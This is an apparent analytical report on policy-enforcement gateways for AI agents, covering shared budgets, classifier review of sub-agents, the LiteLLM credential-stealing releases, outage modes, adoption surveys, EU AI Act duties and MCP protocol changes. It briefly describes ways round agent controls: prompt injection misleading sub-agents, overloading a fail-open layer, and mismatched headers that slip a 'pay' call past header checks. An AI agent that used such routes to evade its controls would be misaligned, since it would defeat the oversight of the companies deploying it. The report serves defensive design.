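Routers could also enforce PLAN's rule by checking each packet on its own. If sub-agents draw on a common sum, the gateways have to share a record. Suppose $2,000 is left and two sub-agents each ask for $1,500 at the same moment through different gateways. If neither gateway has a record of the other request, both requests will go through. Kaptein and colleagues admit that Kyvvu's shared record may miss violations when many agents act at once. *KedgeFlow* (2026) describes a gateway design in which even an attacker-controlled agent cannot claim an allowance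 twice, as long as the shared record is properly coordinated and every route passes through enforcement. Dividing the money in advance, as PLAN's rule requires, avoids the problem but can leave one sub-agent short while another has money to spare.

A company has one advantage over the designers of PLAN, because it can follow all of its own agents, while no router could follow a packet across the whole Internet. It still has to decide how a sub-agent's history should affect the agent that started it. Kaptein and colleagues think the parent agent should inherit at least the highest sensitivity of the data the sub-agent read, but they consider the wider question unsolved.

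In Anthropic's auto mode, the classifier judges a delegated task before the sub-agent receives it, because the sub-agent will assume its instructions come from the user. When the sub-agent finishes, the classifier reviews its actions in case a prompt injection misled it along the way. At that point, the classifier can only attach a warning to the results.

### The gateway as a target

A gateway that holds the passwords keeps them away from the agent, but it also collects them in one place. This is a danger with LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that many teams use to reach models from several companies through one interface, with budgets and records of use. KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026) points out that this use is why LiteLLM holds the most valuable keys in a company's AI systems. LiteLLM mainly handles requests to models, so it is similar to an enforcement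 layer but not a clear example of one.

Attackers got malicious versions of LiteLLM into PyPI, the main public store of Python software, twice in 2026. In March, users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times in about two and a half hours, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). The software sent passwords and keys to the attackers. Mercor, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, confirmed a breach that may have exposed company and user data, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*.

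Later reports put the damage much higher. Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, wrote that the malicious releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations. But the security company SOCRadar found that 95% of those organisations were already in the stolen data before the malicious LiteLLM versions appeared. Most of the exposure began with an earlier attack on the security scanner Trivy, so the larger figure is weak evidence about gateways.

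On October 21, LiteLLM's own release system published another malicious version. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports about 49,000 downloads in roughly two hours. Within hours, the attackers were testing stolen cloud accounts to see which AI models they could use at the owners' expense. The malicious version also took the keys to model providers from the gateway's database, according to KIberblick. By October 26, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

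Much of this could have happened with any popular package. The October version ran whenever Python started, even on machines where nobody was using LiteLLM. The risk specific to a gateway is that its database collects keys. The attackers could profit from those keys without changing any decision about what an agent may do. An attacker who controlled an enforcement layer could also approve forbidden payments, which would be harder to notice than a stolen key.

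A signature would not have warned users in October, because the official release system had signed the malicious version. Wetherall's plan to certify capsule code had the same weakness, since it relied on the certifier being honest and secure. A waiting period would have helped more. PyPI suggests setting computers to ignore any version less than, say, three days old, and it had removed both malicious releases before they reached that age. But urgent security fixes also arrive late unless a company makes an exception for them.

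### Stopping or letting everything through

Every request has to pass through a layer like the one Tran and colleagues propose, so a failure in the layer affects every request. The company must then either block all actions until the layer is working again (failing closed) or let agents continue unchecked (failing open).

A layer that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. During that time, the company's agents stop if the layer fails closed and run unchecked if it fails open. If it fails open, an attacker who can overload the layer can choose when the agents run unchecked. Kaptein and colleagues consider failing closed the only acceptable default where regulation requires a guarantee, and they recommend backup systems to keep the interruptions short.

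The choice can differ by tool. During an outage, the finance department could let the agent keep reading invoices but hold all payments, because a late payment is usually easier to fix than a fraudulent one. Holding actions would not suit an agent that controls a machine if stopping halfway is dangerous.

If only the control plane fails, the sidecars that Tran and colleagues propose could keep applying their last instructions, as the switches in Google's B4 network did. But they would also keep applying permissions that the company had since withdrawn. It would be safer for permissions to expire unless the control plane renews them. A longer expiry period would let agents work through longer outages, but it would also let withdrawn permissions stay in effect for longer.

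## Who would deploy the layer, and whether it would freeze agent protocols

A company that runs AI agents is close to being the customer that active networking lacked. The company loses money if its invoice agent pays a fraudster, and it can put a gateway in front of its own agents without asking anyone else.

### Who gains and who pays

Insurers and regulators would gain too. An insurer that covers losses caused by agents would have fewer claims to pay, so it might charge companies with a layer less or refuse to cover those without one. A regulator would have records to inspect. But neither runs the agents, so they can only press the company that does to deploy a layer. That company would have to pay for the software and the staff who write the rules, and its work would be interrupted whenever the layer wrongly refused an action.

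Some of the benefit also goes to people who pay nothing. If an agent leaks a customer list, the customers suffer much of the harm, and a company that counts only its own losses will spend too little on preventing leaks.

Money does not seem to be the main obstacle. Cybersecurity Insiders' *AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026) surveyed 1,253 security and IT professionals early in the year, with support from Netskope, which sells such controls. 90% expected their organisation to spend more on AI security in the next 12 months. Only 14% named budget as the biggest barrier, while 34% named pressure from the business to adopt AI faster than security could follow. Asked what forces their organisation to change, 52% said regulation and 47% said a breach.

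VentureBeat's *The agent security gap* also suggests that demand for agent security tools rises after something goes wrong. In June 2026, VentureBeat surveyed 107 companies with more than 100 employees, and 54% reported a security incident or near-miss involving an agent. Of those companies, 42.1% planned to add or replace agent security tools within 90 days, compared with 14.0% of the others. The affected companies may run more agents, which would give them both more incidents and more reason to buy. Either way, they have a stronger motive than any operator had for installing active routers, though for many companies that motive comes only after an incident or near-miss.

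### How many companies enforce anything

A third survey comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. According to The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*, it drew on 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026, and the security company Token Security commissioned it. The three surveys give very different pictures, largely because they asked different questions:

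| Survey | Sample | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Insiders | 1,253 people | They can reliably stop a risky agent action before it happens | 9% |
| Cybersecurity Insiders | 1,253 people | They enforce AI policy mainly by blocking in real time at a gateway or proxy | 23% |
| VentureBeat | 107 companies | They enforce limited permissions while the agent runs | 49% |
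| Cloud Security Alliance | 418 people | Agents act alone on low-risk tasks, and people review riskier ones | 53% |

The 9% figure is the closest measure of enforcement-layer use, but it probably understates use among companies that need one. Only 33% of respondents had officially put agents into production. If every organisation that could stop an action were in that group, they would make up 27% of it.

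The larger figures may include much weaker controls. A company can limit an agent's permissions by giving it a restricted password, without checking any of the agent's calls. Human review protects little if the agent decides which tasks are risky. VentureBeat's respondents also chose to take part, and the magazine calls its results directional. VentureBeat's *Agentic security*, which covers a later survey, put the share enforcing limited permissions at two-thirds, but the rise may only reflect differences in who answered.

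Many gateways are available, several of them free, but a launch announcement does not show that any company relies on the product. Surveys are better evidence of use. In June, 82% of VentureBeat's respondents named a model developer's or cloud provider's controls as their main protection. OpenAI's guardrails led with 51%, while each specialist security product was in the low single digits. "Guardrails" can mean filters on what a model writes as well as limits on what an agent does, so the 51% figure does not show how many companies check tool calls. Only 8% of respondents to the Cybersecurity Insiders survey had any policy governing MCP, the interface that many of these gateways read.

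### What the EU's AI Act requires

If regulation drives companies to deploy the layer, demand could come from the European Union's AI Act. For systems the Act classes as high-risk, Article 12 requires automatic logs, and Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee and stop the system. Article 26 requires companies that use these systems to keep the logs for at least six months, among other duties.

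Most of these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them. For stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment, the new date is 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. For systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, it is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

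Neither the logging duty nor the oversight duty requires a check outside the model. Article 14 lets a maker build the oversight measures into the system or specify measures for its customers to take. Logs written by the agent's own software could satisfy Article 12, though logs alone would record a fraudulent payment without preventing it. A gateway would still be a convenient way to meet both duties, because it already records requests and can hold them for a person to review.

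The high-risk rules also leave out many agents. They would normally cover an agent that screens job applicants, but probably not one that only pays suppliers.

The technical standards may matter more than the Act's articles. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives Europe's standards committee time to finish the standards, and that a company that follows them once published is presumed to comply with the Act. If the standards describe a separate enforcement layer, many companies will install one because that is the easiest way to show compliance. Until then, these duties give companies a reason to keep records and appoint people to monitor their systems, but no particular reason to check each tool call.

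### Who owns the checkpoint

A company may write its own policy and still depend on a supplier to enforce it. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports server-side tool execution with AgentCore Gateway* (2026) describes how Amazon's cloud can run an agent's tool calls. The customer names a gateway in its request, and within that single request Amazon's service shows the model the tools behind the gateway and runs the ones the model picks. The customer uses the gateway's settings and Amazon's permission system to decide which tools are available.

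This saves the customer from writing a program to forward the calls. But the calls no longer go through the customer's own software, so another supplier's layer would have to sit behind Amazon's gateway. Tran and colleagues instead put the control plane inside the company's own trusted zone, which leaves the company free to choose its supplier but gives it more to run.

The suppliers have mixed incentives. Router makers did not adopt ForCES, which could have let competitors in. But makers of AI models gain from a common interface to tools, because an agent is worth more if it can use every company's software. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 and a year later gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had set up with OpenAI and Block under the Linux Foundation. Google gave the Linux Foundation its Agent2Agent protocol, which agents from different makers use to pass work to one another.

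The suppliers have less reason to make policies portable, because a customer with hundreds of rules in one cloud's format is less likely to leave. A gateway's rules can already cover agents built on different models. Amazon's service, for example, works with every model offered through the same programming interface. Moving the rules to another supplier's gateway is harder. However, GitHub's *MCP Gateway Specification* defines a settings file that lists each server's permitted tools, and other gateways could read such a list fairly easily.

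A spending limit is harder to move, because MCP standardises how an agent calls a tool but lets each supplier name the tool and its parameters. One bank might offer `pay(account, amount)` and another `transfer(recipient, cents)`. The finance department would have to rewrite its $2,000 rule for the second bank. If someone copied the number 2,000 unchanged, the limit would be $20.

Common rules are furthest along for identity. An IETF draft called ID-JAG, or Cross App Access, lets a company's login system approve an agent's access to another company's service. Suez (2026), in *Agentgateway out the gate with support for the 2026-07-28 MCP specification*, reports that an official MCP extension now builds on it. In Okta's *Survey* of 150 people, 95% said Cross App Access would make them more confident about deploying AI, though Okta sells login systems and has an interest in that answer. The draft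 covers whether an agent may connect to a bank, but not whether a particular payment is right.

### How often MCP has changed

MCP's designers have so far been able to keep changing the protocol. Its versions are named by date, starting with 5 November 2024 and followed by 26 March, 18 June and 25 November 2025, and 28 July 2026. The average gap of about five months is short compared with the eight to ten years that active networking's supporters complained of, although publishing a version is much easier than getting everyone to adopt it.

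The July version was the largest revision since the launch, and Model Context Protocol's *2026-07-28 release candidate* (2026) says that it broke compatibility. Previously, an agent's software opened a session with a handshake, and the server could reply with a session number that the software had to include in every later request. A company running several copies of a server had to send all of a session's requests to the same copy or share session records among the copies. In the new version, every request carries all the information a server needs, including the protocol version number, so any copy can answer it.

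Before this revision, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, MCP had no formal policy for removing features, and a breaking change could arrive without warning. The designers have now adopted several rules to make later changes less painful:

- A feature must stay for at least 12 months after the designers mark it for removal.
- New functions can start as optional extensions, which both sides have to support before they use them, and which have their own version numbers.
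- A proposal for the standard cannot become final until the official test suite includes a matching test.
- A server that does not support the requested version must reply with a list of those it does support, so that the other side can choose one.

These rules do more to keep the designers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) from breaking other people's software than to keep that software from blocking the designers' changes. The designers use the test suite to grade MCP's official programming libraries, but a company may never run its gateway through it. MCP's list of changes also contains nothing like GREASE, the meaningless values that browsers send to expose devices that reject anything unfamiliar, though something similar would be simple to add.

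The new version also does the opposite of QUIC, which hides as much as it can from devices on the path. HTTP requests must now repeat the type of request and the tool's name in headers outside the main message. Model Context Protocol's *HTTP Standardization* explains that this lets gateways and similar devices handle a request without opening the message. A tool's supplier can also mark values to be copied into headers.

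A hostile program could exploit this by writing `read_invoice` in the header and `pay` in the message, so servers that process the message must reject any request in which the two disagree. Older versions of the protocol lack this rule, so the proposal advises gateways that enforce policy by header to refuse requests in those versions. A gateway that follows this advice pushes people towards newer versions, whereas the firewalls that froze TLS and QUIC held them to old ones. But Zuplo, a gateway vendor, warns that a proxy will now break the connection if it removes headers it does not recognise.

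### How quickly gateways caught up

Several gateways supported the July revision very quickly. Suez, writing for the open-source project agentgateway, reports that the project released a version that supported it on 27 July, a day before the final specification, and a correction two days later. The standard test server for MCP had not yet moved to the new version when he wrote, so the gateway was ahead of an endpoint. The project could prepare because the protocol's designers had fixed the text on 21 May and allowed about ten weeks for testing.

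Amazon announced support in its gateway on the day of the release. Classmethod's *I Tried Enabling MCP 2026-07-28 on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway* (2026) tested it two days later and found that requests in both the new and previous versions worked. Another gateway added support about three weeks after the release, according to *MCP 2026-07-28 Support in AISIX AI Gateway*. Companies in the 2012 middlebox survey, by contrast, upgraded their devices about every four years.

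The makers of these products wanted to advertise that they were up to date, so they probably updated faster than average. A gateway that a company installed two years ago and hasn't updated since would be further behind. Companies also have a good reason to delay updates, because the two malicious releases of LiteLLM reached the people who updated immediately.

The failures users have documented since July mostly involve old protocol versions. AWS tells customers that its gateway handles compatibility with older versions, but when Classmethod connected it to Amazon Connect, Amazon's own call-centre service, in August, no tools appeared. Classmethod found in the logs that Amazon Connect was using the March 2025 version, but the gateway accepted only the two newest by default. Adding the old version to the gateway's settings solved the problem.

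*ChatGPT integration fails with MCP protocol version / clientCapabilities error* (2026), a report by a user of the project-management service awork, describes another failure from the same month. A connection that had worked for about a month began to fail because requests labelled with the November 2025 version contained a field from the July version. The report gives no sign that a gateway was involved, so one of the endpoints was probably at fault.

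Endpoints can be very slow to change. AndyPol's Oracle forum post, *SQLcl MCP protocol version compatibility (2024-11-05 vs 2025-11-25)*, reported that a 2026 release of an Oracle database tool still offered only the first version of MCP. A gateway can help by translating between old and new versions. agentgateway's *Spec compatibility* describes one that lets clients and servers from both sides of the July change work together. Such a gateway also removes some of the pressure on Oracle to update.

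### Where gateways have held features back

The clearest signs of freezing come from the connection between an agent and its model, where many companies also put a gateway. Anthropic's Claude Code uses a header to tell the model's server which experimental features it is using. On 13 February 2026, it began listing features in that header that only Anthropic's servers accepted. The LiteLLM gateway forwarded the header to other companies' servers too, which rejected the requests, and users had failures for about three hours.

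According to LiteLLM's incident report, the gateway now forwards one of these headers only if it is on a list for the destination server, and drops the rest. This prevents a repeat of February's failure, but it also blocks a new feature until someone adds its header to the list. LiteLLM reduces the delay by letting a gateway fetch a new list every 24 hours without restarting. When Google changed one bit of QUIC in 2016, a firewall had no such way to get updates.

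Anthropic's *LLM gateway protocol*, a guide for companies that run gateways, warns against forwarding only a fixed list of known headers and fields to a server that uses Anthropic's format. A gateway that does this will break new features as soon as they are released.

Anthropic already turns off some Claude Code hints by default for this reason. The hints help a gateway schedule requests or work out which agent sent them. Claude Code leaves them off when a company sets up its own gateway address, because a proxy that rejects unknown headers would fail the whole request. As a result, many gateways that could use the hints don't receive them by default. The loss is small, since a company can turn them on with one setting, but a browser maker reasons the same way when it withdraws a change because of somebody's firewall.

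Claude Code also works around many rejections. If a server or gateway refuses certain features, Claude Code resends the request without them and often omits them from later requests too. This sensibly lets the user keep working, but the user may never learn that a feature is missing and so have no reason to complain to the gateway's maker. Many of these workarounds depend on the exact wording of the error message, so a gateway that rewrites errors can prevent the recovery, and nobody can safely change the original wording.

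Anthropic's advice also conflicts with one job of an enforcement layer, redacting sensitive data. The guide tells companies to inspect requests without modifying them, because some features need a header and a field in the message to arrive together. The server may also reject a conversation if its earlier contents have changed since the model last replied, which could happen if a layer blacks out a bank account number in messages to the model. A layer that edits only tool calls avoids this problem.

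This evidence is thin. It shows one agent maker adapting to gateways and one gateway adopting a list that could delay new features, while on the tool side the July revision went through with few documented problems. MCP is also young. Its designers could make a clean break in 2026, but the next one will be harder if thousands more companies have built policies on the present format.

Researchers could get a better answer by adapting Honda and colleagues' TCP experiment to agents. Volunteers would send harmless tool calls through their companies' gateways, some with a header or field that no current product uses, and repeat each call over a direct connection to rule out faults in the server. If the share of gateways that removed or rejected the unfamiliar headers and fields rose from year to year, agent protocols would be freezing. An easier test is whether Anthropic can turn on its hints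 for everyone in the next year or so without causing many failed requests. If it can, gateways are keeping up with protocol changes.
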